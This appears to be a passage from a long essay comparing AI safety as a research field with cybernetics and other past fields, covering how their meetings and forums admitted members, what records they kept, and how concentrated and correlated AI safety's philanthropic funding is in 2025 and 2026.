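AI came out of the same circles as cybernetics and had many of the same faults after the two split. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes AI's first three decades as rich in theories and full of unproductive tribalism. Government funders, afraid of falling behind in a global technology race, gave the field huge grants and little oversight. The projects did not live up to the hype, and in the late 1980s interest and funding fell in what researchers called an "AI winter".

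The American government then pressed the field to adopt benchmarking. Researchers tested their programs on the same sets of examples and ranked them by how accurately they predicted the right answers. They no longer had to settle their theoretical disputes, and newcomers could easily see what counted as progress. Koch and Peterson think benchmarking also had serious drawbacks, because outside funders now set the agenda and researchers had little reason to explore approaches that did not raise their scores.

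AI lasted for about thirty years with governments as its main patrons and without agreed problems or a reliable way to judge its own work. When grants ran out, researchers with university posts could presumably wait for funding to return. A field that consists of conferences and project money has no such posts to support people between grants, so disagreement may do it much more harm.

### Cryonics and nanotechnology made enemies

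Muehlhauser also describes two fields that stayed small. Cryonics means freezing people whom present-day medicine cannot save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of tiny machines to build objects by placing atoms precisely. Eric Drexler and a few others had promoted the idea since the mid-1980s.

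Advocates of both fields wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and got plenty of media attention. This annoyed cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, and chemists, who felt that speculation was getting more notice than their research. The advocates also openly dismissed these neighbouring sciences, from which they might otherwise have recruited.

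Neighbouring fields reacted by shutting them out. According to one history, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed a professional society's rules to keep them from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. A cryonicist wrote that history, so it may be one-sided. In nanotechnology, the US government largely left Drexler out of the national research programme it set up in the early 2000s, and most of what is now called "nanotechnology" is chemistry and materials science done by people who did not share his field's central idea.

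An obvious alternative explanation is that reviving the frozen dead and building molecular assemblers may not be feasible. Muehlhauser acknowledges this and is very unsure that bad relations with other scientists made much difference. Still, both fields survived largely because of philanthropists, which shows that patrons can keep a field alive without making it grow.

Cybernetics only partly resembles them. Some scientists resented its publicity too, but that publicity followed real technical work, and hostility from neighbouring fields was not its main problem.

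### The fields compared

The table rates these fields on the five marks of an established field. The ratings are rough inferences from the histories. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology share a row because their records are similar.

| Field | Long-term posts | Students | Agreed problems and teaching material | Own ways of judging work | Several sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics, by 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
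| Phage group, by the 1960s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| AI, 1956–1987 | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | Mostly governments |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, to 2017 | Few | Few | Weak | Weak | Mostly philanthropists |
| Cybernetics, to 1975 | Few | Few | No | Weak | Some |

All of these fields began with an informal base, so an informal start cannot explain why only some of them lasted. Survival correlates much more strongly with having posts and students, but that is partly because having them is a large part of what it means for a field to survive. It is more useful to ask why some fields got them.

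In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) draw on a range of successes and failures to propose four conditions that help such movements. A movement is more likely to emerge when scholars of high standing are dissatisfied with prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources such as research money, jobs and prestige, if its members have places where they regularly meet possible recruits, and if they connect their ideas to the concerns of people already in the field.

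Cybernetics had eminent founders and, for some years, money and wide appeal, but it gave recruits little contact with its practitioners. Even after the Macy conferences, the BCL was one of very few places where a student could meet cyberneticians every day. Wundt's laboratory, the Cold Spring Harbor course and Manne's seminars all existed to bring in new people.

Resources also depend on who stands to gain. Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938, not many more than attended the first Macy conference. Its ideas dominated British and American economic policy by the 1980s. Muehlhauser suspects that the biggest reason was that its policies favoured large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. Bioethics had no such backers, but hospitals, courts and medical schools needed what it offered, whereas no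 comparable institutions needed cybernetics.

### How far a few cases can be trusted

Bioethics began informally and succeeded, so fields with informal beginnings do not always fail. But a handful of cases cannot show how often such fields succeed. Historians write about fields that became important, and Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because good sources were available. The success rate would be much lower if it included all the discussion circles that met for a few years and left no trace.

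There are also too few cases to separate the possible causes. Bioethics had an area of authority that no one had claimed, a textbook, several funders, helpful court cases and, in Muehlhauser's view, a lot of luck. Any one of these might have been unnecessary. He warns that his account of bioethics, the field he studied most carefully, "might be substantially wrong", and that his impressions of the others are even more likely to be mistaken. Mullins's model has a similar weakness, as Harvey notes that it rests on one group of biologists and a few unsystematic illustrations from elsewhere.

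Frickel has made the same complaint about his own subject. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview for MIRI, he said that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and that he would rather see studies that compare many movements across disciplines and countries. The interview also shows that people in AI safety were asking how new fields succeed well before the community was large.

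Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology* describes a project that followed 22 research areas in the life sciences in Germany, Britain and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century. Attention and money went to the areas where competition for academic jobs was already fiercest. The researchers conclude that universities are good at supporting promising ideas close to what they already do but may overlook more unusual ones. That tendency would have put cybernetics at a disadvantage however well its founders had organised it.

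The other study, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), measured how far the influence of papers in biomedical subfields spread beyond the people and topics they came from. Subfields whose influence spread less were more likely to suffer an abrupt collapse of attention, and failing to reach other groups of scientists mattered more than failing to reach other topics. The study suggests this is because close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and resources, so outsiders are less able to reproduce their findings. On this evidence, a small circle of friends is a risk if it stays closed. Cybernetics had nearly the opposite problem, since engineers, biologists and therapists used its ideas without becoming cyberneticians.

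## Do workshops and forums leave AI safety as exposed as the Macy conferences left cybernetics?

Small private meetings can harm a young field by keeping out people who would have continued the work, and by leaving too little in writing for anyone else to learn what the members found out. The Macy conferences did some of both. AI safety also has private meetings, but it has had public web forums for much of its history, so it could exclude people without also leaving too little in writing.

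### How the Macy conferences chose their members

Frank Fremont-Smith, who headed the Macy Foundation's medical office, arranged the conferences. He first planned a meeting for biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, the people closest to McCulloch's work, and added social scientists on Bateson's advice. Each conference lasted two days or slightly more, and the members spent most of it arguing rather than listening to papers. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, a core group of about 20 came regularly, and more than 40 guests attended over the seven years. Most guests came only once, including Ross Ashby, who became one of the most cited cyberneticians.

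Fremont-Smith had planned for at most five guests at a time and first exceeded that number in March 1947. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences describes several cases of members proposing guests. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver recommended Hans-Lukas Teuber, who joined the core group one meeting later. Bateson and a colleague wanted the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson to join too, but others objected, and Erikson was uneasy with the group's interest in machines.

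Von Neumann's candidate was Max Delbrück, the leader of the phage group. The members expected him to join, but he came only once, in 1948, and in the 1960s he described the meeting as "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". He may have judged it more harshly in hindsight. Still, cybernetics lost a man who was unusually good at training successors, although in his case the group was willing to admit him.

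Choosing guests this way left odd gaps. Wiener and von Neumann told the first conference that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist attended any of the ten conferences.

The format had no obvious place for students either. The American Society for Cybernetics describes the participants as "all eminent in their many respective fields", and a graduate student had to hope that a supervisor would pass on the ideas. In 1946 the members tried to reach more people. Bateson organised an extra meeting for social scientists, and Wiener and McCulloch spoke at a conference of the New York Academy of Sciences. These events still did much less to train students than the phage group's summer course.

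### What the conferences left in writing

The first five conferences, by all accounts the liveliest, left no published proceedings, though the organisers had not meant to keep them secret. They tried to record and transcribe the early meetings but got very little they could use. Mead took notes in a personal shorthand that nobody else can read. After the third conference, McCulloch wrote a summary of the main points so far but sent it only to people who had attended.

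The first published proceedings of the Macy conferences cover the sixth, in 1949. Von Foerster edited the proceedings, assisted by Mead and Teuber. Teuber thought the last conference had so little content that he threatened to resign if anyone published the discussion. The members compromised by printing only the papers, two years after the conference. The surviving proceedings have since come out in a new edition, as Umpleby notes, but historians depend on scattered notes and participants' memories for the early meetings.

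An outsider in 1948 could therefore read Wiener's book but could not follow the arguments behind it. The members sometimes seemed to lose track of those arguments too. Gerard told the first conference that the brain was much more analogue than digital. Four years later he opened the seventh with essentially the same point and set off another long, frustrating debate. A written record might have helped a little, although many of the members had attended both conferences.

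The missing record probably did cybernetics less damage than the restricted membership. Proceedings came out for the last five Macy conferences, but the field still trained few successors.

### A computer network that ran out of money

In the late 1970s, when the American Society for Cybernetics was holding no meetings, some cyberneticians kept in touch by computer. Umpleby had won a National Science Foundation grant to try out electronic communication in small research communities, and he used it to connect former members of the BCL with systems scientists across the United States and a few in Europe. They were one of nine academic groups on the Electronic Information Exchange System at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and their official subject was general systems theory.

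Participants exchanged email and held written group discussions, much as people do on a forum today. They typed at terminals that had no computing power of their own and connected by telephone through modems. At first the modems carried about 30 characters a second, so a page of text took a minute or so to arrive.

The network lasted three years. The grant had paid for the long-distance calls, and the universities would not take over the bill when the grant ran out. Almost fifteen more years passed before costs fell far enough for academics to use email regularly.

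Umpleby does not say why the universities refused. The calls were expensive, and universities might well have refused other fields too. But cyberneticians had hardly any departments that could have covered the phone bill as an ordinary expense, and presumably no single university saw much reason to pay for a conversation among people all over the country.

The network did have one lasting effect. The society elected Umpleby president because he had moderated the discussions, and in the early 1980s it began organising conferences again. So an online group can help a scattered field through a difficult period, as long as someone keeps paying for it.

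### How people get into AI safety's meetings and forums

AI safety's workshops and strategy meetings have often been by invitation as well, and some are becoming more frequent. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its Alignment Workshop would go from two events a year to three and reach new regions, including Asia. FAR.AI also runs a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety.

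The online forums are easier to enter. Newcomers can post on LessWrong without belonging to any institution, and many alignment researchers read it. The AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is much more selective. According to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page that dates mostly from 2021, the Forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. The administrators did not expect the group to grow quickly.

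Working on alignment for a living is not enough to become a member of the AI Alignment Forum. The administrators watch the Forum and LessWrong, and may invite someone whose LessWrong posts members keep promoting, usually once several members are excited about that person's work. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly. According to *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the notice they see after submitting, the post appears on LessWrong at once and the Forum accepts or rejects it within three days.

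These rules have annoyed people whom the field would presumably like to keep. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a machine learning researcher recounts applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing after the first application. The researcher then co-wrote a post for the Forum summarising 70 papers on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, but could not answer comments on it there. An administrator replied that the team accepted almost no applications and preferred to issue invitations. The team had considered this researcher and decided against membership, but the administrator admitted to not having followed interpretability closely and thought this might be a blind spot.

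The main problem with choosing people by acquaintance is that even fair-minded selectors may miss good people, because they can only invite those whose work they know. A moderator answering the question *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* said that one way in was to be "someone whose name I recognize because of the AI alignment work". Another was to attend an event whose participants the moderators thought should be members.

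The administrators had a reasonable defence. They compared membership to a seat on a conference committee, which outsiders also rarely get by applying, and thought it easier to submit a post than a journal article. They estimated that giving reasons for every rejection would have taken two or three full-time staff. Authors whose posts the Forum turns down are also far better off than people whom Fremont-Smith did not invite, because their posts stay on LessWrong, where anyone can read them and reply.

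### A community that reads the same books

Ahmed and colleagues made the most detailed study of how these forums work with the rest of the community. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says they started with the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's short-lived charity, to see who was doing AI safety work. They then examined four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

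Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Two of the movements behind it are effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They illustrate how the community recruits with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some online forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she keeps reading safety papers on the forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her career is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

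Ahmed says in the interview that people post research on the forums without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because the subject feels urgent. Recruits mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they tend to have read the same few books.

The members of the Macy group were on friendly terms but came from very different disciplines, and they could not agree on what "digital" meant. AI safety researchers have more of the common ground that cybernetics lacked. This should make it easier for them to train successors, but it also makes them more likely to all overlook the same mistake.

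The study is limited as evidence of insularity. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works but do not measure how often it ignores outsiders, and they deliberately leave out neighbouring communities, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed is also a firm critic of the community and calls some of its ideas "hype" in the interview. The research began in 2022, when the community was much smaller.

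### Friends, strangers and peer review

Several AI safety researchers describe a reliance on people they already know. Alex Altair, who had recently been recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take on someone he knows, because he has to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they do not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tend to answer that they don't know how to write such papers, that they are too busy, or, as a regular at the Macy conferences could also have said, that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

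Researchers who talk only to one another may repeat others' work. People in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Umpleby similarly complains that complexity researchers reinvented what cyberneticians already knew. In his example, though, outsiders repeated the cyberneticians' work, while here AI safety researchers are accused of repeating the work of outsiders.

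Peer review is supposed to catch poorly supported claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs stricter checks than ordinary machine learning. An ordinary paper has to show that a system can do something, while a safety paper may have to show that a system will never do something, even when someone tries to make it misbehave, and a high average score is poor evidence of that.

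Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and the reported margin of error allows a true rate of independent checking as high as 28%. More seriously, a paper that reports a result for the first time can hardly cite someone else's replication of it, and Navaie did not apply the same test to ordinary machine learning papers. The pilot suggests that outside checks are uncommon in alignment research, but it cannot show that forums are to blame.

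Conference review also has serious problems. So many overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to review papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, added to its ethics page a long statement condemning the practice. Safety researchers who skip this kind of review may not lose much.

### The case for forums

The best argument for forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. An alignment researcher can post a result on a forum and have criticism of it by the next day. The Alignment Forum's founders thought immediate publication and reader ratings would serve a young field better than journals.

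But researchers who need to publish quickly can do so before review without skipping it altogether. Machine learning researchers routinely post a preprint first and then submit the paper to a conference. Readers' votes are also a poor substitute for review because they come without reasons. Comments can give reasons, and Transformer, though generally critical of the field's habits, says the two forums host detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely offer.

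Forums are also free to read and easy to join. Several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Alignment Forum in its first three years. A student anywhere can read the whole argument about an idea, including the objections its author never answered. Nobody could do that with the early Macy conferences, and few people can with a journal article.

Some readers who commented on Transformer's article thought its criticism was out of date. One wrote that most participants in MATS, the best-known fellowship programme, publish at a main conference. Another wrote that AI safety groups no longer recruit mainly among effective altruists and their friends, and that the training organisation BlueDot Impact buys advertisements on LinkedIn. The comments give no figures, but they are plausible. A programme that receives thousands of applications cannot choose only among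 people its staff already know.

### Conferences and societies in 2026

AI safety now has a professional society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian group, a committee under Stuart Russell began planning it in May 2024, and it became a legal non-profit that November. This was 24 years after MIRI's founding, so AI safety went even longer without a society than cybernetics did. But IASEAI started while AI safety was growing fast, whereas the American Society for Cybernetics started long after the Macy group had scattered.

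IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* says that the event was free but by invitation, and that people could ask for a place by submitting a statement of interest or a proposed talk. This is more open than waiting for a member to suggest your name. The organisers also put recordings online, and ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, links to them.

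More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second IASEAI conference in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. AAAI Press, the publishing arm of a long-established AI society, publishes the accepted papers and gives each one a permanent identifier. The proceedings, dated July 2026, contain 58 items.

The association takes a broad view of safety. One paper in the proceedings is about which tasks people would like robots to take over, and another is about how to stop language models from revealing private information. Both count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad conception, but neither concerns the catastrophes that mainly worry the community around LessWrong. The conference on AI, ethics and society is similarly broad, with organisers from computer science, law, the social sciences and philosophy.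 It held its ninth meeting in Malmö in October 2026, and AAAI (2026) published the proceedings.

Researchers can also send safety papers to the big machine learning conferences or to workshops attached to them. SC4AI, a workshop on using theories of voting and collective choice to make AI safe and ethical, took submissions until late November for a meeting in Montreal in February 2027. Journals matter less, as in the rest of machine learning.

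So AI safety researchers who want formal review have venues for it, unlike most cyberneticians in 1950. But 58 items a year is few compared with the Alignment Forum's 2,000 posts in three years, even allowing for posts that are only a few paragraphs long. The community that worries most about advanced AI still does much of its arguing on forums.

### Acquaintance matters more than the record

The parallel with the Macy conferences holds only in that AI safety also chooses people by acquaintance, though to a lesser degree. A stranger can get a hearing on LessWrong or submit a paper to a workshop, but knowing the right people still helps in getting Forum membership or a job on a small team. Links between institutions may also depend on individuals. In *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, sociologists mapped who works with whom in AI safety and found that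 researchers with mixed backgrounds connect universities with companies.

AI safety is also unlikely to die out for lack of recruits. Most Macy guests came once and went back to their own subjects, so the group gained few recruits, whereas AI safety has plenty. But many of them learn the subject from the same forums and friends, so the more likely harm is that the field stays wrong about something for longer than it should.

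AI safety mostly avoids the loss of records that cybernetics suffered. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum preserve failed ideas and unfinished arguments, which the early Macy conferences lost almost entirely. The two forums share a database and a staff, so the archive depends on one team and its funders. But people can copy a public website, which they could never do with the conversations at the Macy conferences.

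AI safety could lose the work that is never made public. McCulloch opened the ninth Macy conference, in 1952, by complaining that secrecy prevented von Neumann and another member from discussing their projects. Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their researchers could publish, and forums cannot preserve findings that those researchers are not allowed to post.

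## How exposed is AI safety to the loss of a few funders?

Cybernetics lost its American patrons twice. The Macy Foundation ended its conferences in 1953, which left the field without its meeting place, and in the early 1970s Congress cut off most of the BCL's money. AI safety is much richer, but one couple will probably supply more than half of its philanthropic money in 2026. Several other large donors owe their fortunes to AI companies, so a fall in those companies' shares could shrink many of those fortunes at once.

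### How cybernetics lost its patrons

The Macy Foundation did not pay the members' salaries, so nobody lost a job when it stopped funding the conferences. It also had reasonable grounds to stop, since Wiener and von Neumann had already left and it had other conferences to pay for.

Hotel rooms and train fares must have cost little compared with research grants, and another patron could easily have taken over the payments, but none did. Cybernetics had no national society to organise meetings until 1964.

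The Mansfield Amendment did more direct damage, because the air force and the navy paid for most of the BCL's research. In the 1950s and 1960s the American armed forces supported a great deal of basic science with no obvious military use. During the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield persuaded Congress to stop this with an amendment to the defence budget for 1970, which let the military pay for research only if it had a clear connection with a military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but officials remained cautious. Von Foerster's group was by then turning to the study of observers, which had no obvious military function.

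The BCL found no other funder as large and closed in 1975. Von Foerster retired at about the same time, so lack of money was probably not the only cause. If funding had been secure, the university might have looked for a successor, and a younger director might have found new funding. AI laboratories also depended largely on defence money, but the big ones survived the amendment. They had many more students, and they wrote programs that a military official could imagine using.

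Having two main funders, the air force and the navy, made the BCL no safer than having one, because both had to obey the same law.

### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, is a detailed public list of AI safety's donors. Manifund is one of the 13 funders listed, because it runs a website where people can fund AI safety projects. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses from public information. Some of the funders listed, such as Lightcone Commons, mostly pass on other people's money. Lightcone Commons is a platform whose funders share the cost of projects they all like and can leave at any time. The list excludes government grants and AI companies' own spending on safety.

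| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
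| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not known | $10m | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
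| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donors who use its website |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by the fund it replaced, and new donations |

The known figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so the field's philanthropic income may more than triple in a year. Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Tuna, supply most of Coefficient's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tallinn co-founded Skype.

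The smaller funders have different priorities. Tallinn's include ways to restrict AI, such as off-switches and speed limits. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe, Schmidt Sciences on academic research, and Macroscopic on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. A researcher whom one funder turns down may still suit another, so having several funders helps even when they are small.

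The 2025 figures are much firmer than those for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, but by November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum and also covers animal welfare and other causes.

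Coefficient's $1 billion figure is better supported. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expect to make about that much in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026. Its public lists showed only about $287 million for the year by mid-October, but they leave out some very large grants. The largest of these, announced in July, is $160 million to one organisation, Resolution. That is more than any of the ten smallest funders in the table expects to give in the whole year.

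### Measuring the concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market is. For donors, the index is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of total funding. It is 1 for a field with a single donor and 0.1 for a field with ten equal donors.

In 2025, Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation gave a total of $499 million. Coefficient gave 82% of it, Longview 12%, Macroscopic 6% and the OpenAI Foundation nothing. The sum of the squared shares, an index of concentration, was 0.69. On the figures for 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 65% and the index to 0.46. Across all 13 funders, Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, and the index from 0.54 to 0.33.

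Some money appears twice in these figures, and some of Moskovitz's money appears under other funders' names. He is providing $29 million of the roughly $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round of 2026. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. BlueDot's grants come partly from a large Coefficient grant, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The estimate below groups the 2026 money by original donor as far as the public figures allow. It leaves out BlueDot, combines Tallinn's two contributions and subtracts the smaller overlaps.

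| Basis of the calculation | Largest source's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four funders, 2025 | 82% | 0.69 |
| Four funders, 2026 | 65% | 0.46 |
| All funders, 2025 | 72% | 0.54 |
| All funders, 2026 | 54% | 0.33 |
| By original donor, 2026 | 56% | 0.36 |
| By original donor, 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 65% | 0.45 |

Removing the overlaps makes less difference than one might expect, because Tuna and Moskovitz's share was already large. They account for about $1,034 million of $1,835 million. The OpenAI Foundation's grants matter more, because if they don't appear, the field will be only a little less concentrated in 2026 than in 2025.

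One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration. AI safety's number was about 1.9 for 2025 and is about 2.8 for 2026.

In an established field, no single funder can shut down most of the work by changing their mind. AI safety isn't there yet, since Tuna and Moskovitz could withdraw more than half of its philanthropic money. But the other donors together expect to give about $800 million in 2026, well above the $566 million that everyone on the list gave in 2025. Losing Coefficient would be very painful for organisations that have hired staff because of this year's grants, but it would not leave the field as poor as the BCL.

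### The same few people give much of the advice

Separate donors may still rely on the same judgement. Coefficient says it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give away. If it concluded that a line of research was useless, several donors might lose interest in that research at the same time.

Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking. Manifund counted the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety at the 13 funders, including operations and communications staff, with 75 at Coefficient. Staff at the other funders often know one another and sometimes hold two positions. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt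 Sciences.

This makes the loss of Coefficient harder to repair than the dollar figures suggest. A new billionaire could replace the money fairly quickly but would also need people who can tell good projects from bad ones. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, says grantmakers are already so scarce that much of the new money may take years to spend.

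### A crash could hit many donors at once

A low index is reassuring only if donors' fortunes rise and fall separately. If every donor in the table had to cut its giving by 80%, the total for 2026 would fall from $1,835 million to $367 million, but the index would still be 0.36 because each donor's share would stay the same.

A simple formula from portfolio theory shows how much this matters. Suppose that each donor's giving varies from year to year by the same percentage, σ, and that every pair of donors has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their giving varies independently and 1 if it moves in perfect step. If H is the index, total giving varies by:

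σ × √(H + ρ(1 − H))

If donors are independent, the fall in the index from 0.54 to 0.36 lowers the variation from 0.73σ to 0.60σ. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the same fall lowers it only from 0.95σ to 0.93σ. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and 0.8 is just an illustration. But if adding donors also makes their giving highly correlated, the field's funding could become less secure than it was with fewer donors.

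The correlation is probably high. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) values at about $130 billion. Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth in AI. Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote his questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy and then collected comments from about five people.

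He first asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about the labs, thought the chance was "not that low". The commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. These are only guesses, but a field that plans several years ahead should take even a 10% chance seriously.

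Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company sold them at $83, and that they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) puts the company's value that evening at $1.75 trillion. Cameron puts it at $1.27 trillion, but the higher figure fits the share prices better.

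Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts this at $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees also intend to give, and the company matches their gifts of shares with its own. But many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the price collapses before then, the money will disappear before any charity receives it.

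Even after an 80% fall, though, the founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion, twelve times what all the donors in the table expect to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is about 0.2% of its stake and would be about 1% after such a fall. For these donors, the limit on AI safety spending is how much of their money they want to use for it. Pollard's article is mostly about charities for global poverty and animal welfare. Anthropic plans to give 5% of its shares to a separate fund, and has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of that money.

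Existing donors may be in more danger, because they are spending faster in the expectation that others will soon join them. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. If the new donors' shares then collapsed, Coefficient would have less in reserve than if it had never expected their money.

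One of Chen's commenters wondered whether this would matter, since money for AI safety might be "worth much less in that world". The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that the budget for checking AI systems would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. The answer depends on why the shares fall. If AI systems stop improving, there is less to fear and more time to prepare. But competition could destroy the labs' profits while their models kept improving, or a government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot, to use Chen's example. In either case, much of the money would be gone while the danger remained.

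Politics could also affect several donors at once, as it did for the BCL. Coefficient's founders and some of Anthropic's founders have ties to effective altruism, which the Trump White House has sharply criticised. A change in the tax rules for foundations would affect many of the donors in the table, whatever shares they owned.

The stock market listing gives donors a way to reduce this risk. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but once the restrictions end, Anthropic's founders and employees can sell theirs and invest the proceeds elsewhere until they donate the money. A charity that receives shares can also sell them and reinvest. How exposed AI safety is to a crash in 2028 will depend a good deal on how many of these donors and charities sell in 2027.

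### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety has already lost one large donor suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and his charity, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed with it. According to Longterm Wiki's *coefficient giving*, the fund had granted $132 million since opening earlier that year, including about $32 million for AI safety.

The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that it would probably not honour many of the grants it had promised. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises were suddenly without income. Some grantees also lost money they had already received, whereas the Macy Foundation and the American military never asked cybernetics researchers to return any. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million, and the bankruptcy administrators tried to recover money from other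 grantees.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) filled part of the gap. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, and Tallinn's fund also helped some of them. But Open Philanthropy had to pause most of its new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out what it could afford. The main replacement for FTX's money was another technology fortune, Moskovitz's, which had shrunk that year because Facebook's share price had fallen steeply.

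The field recovered from FTX's collapse and kept growing, but this was a fairly mild test. The largest donor survived it, and $32 million is less than 2% of what the field expects to receive in 2026. Tuna and Moskovitz's money for 2026 is about 32 times as much, and no other donor has the staff to replace it.

Three years after FTX collapsed, Coefficient still supplied 72% of the listed money for AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but that may be true only in animal welfare.

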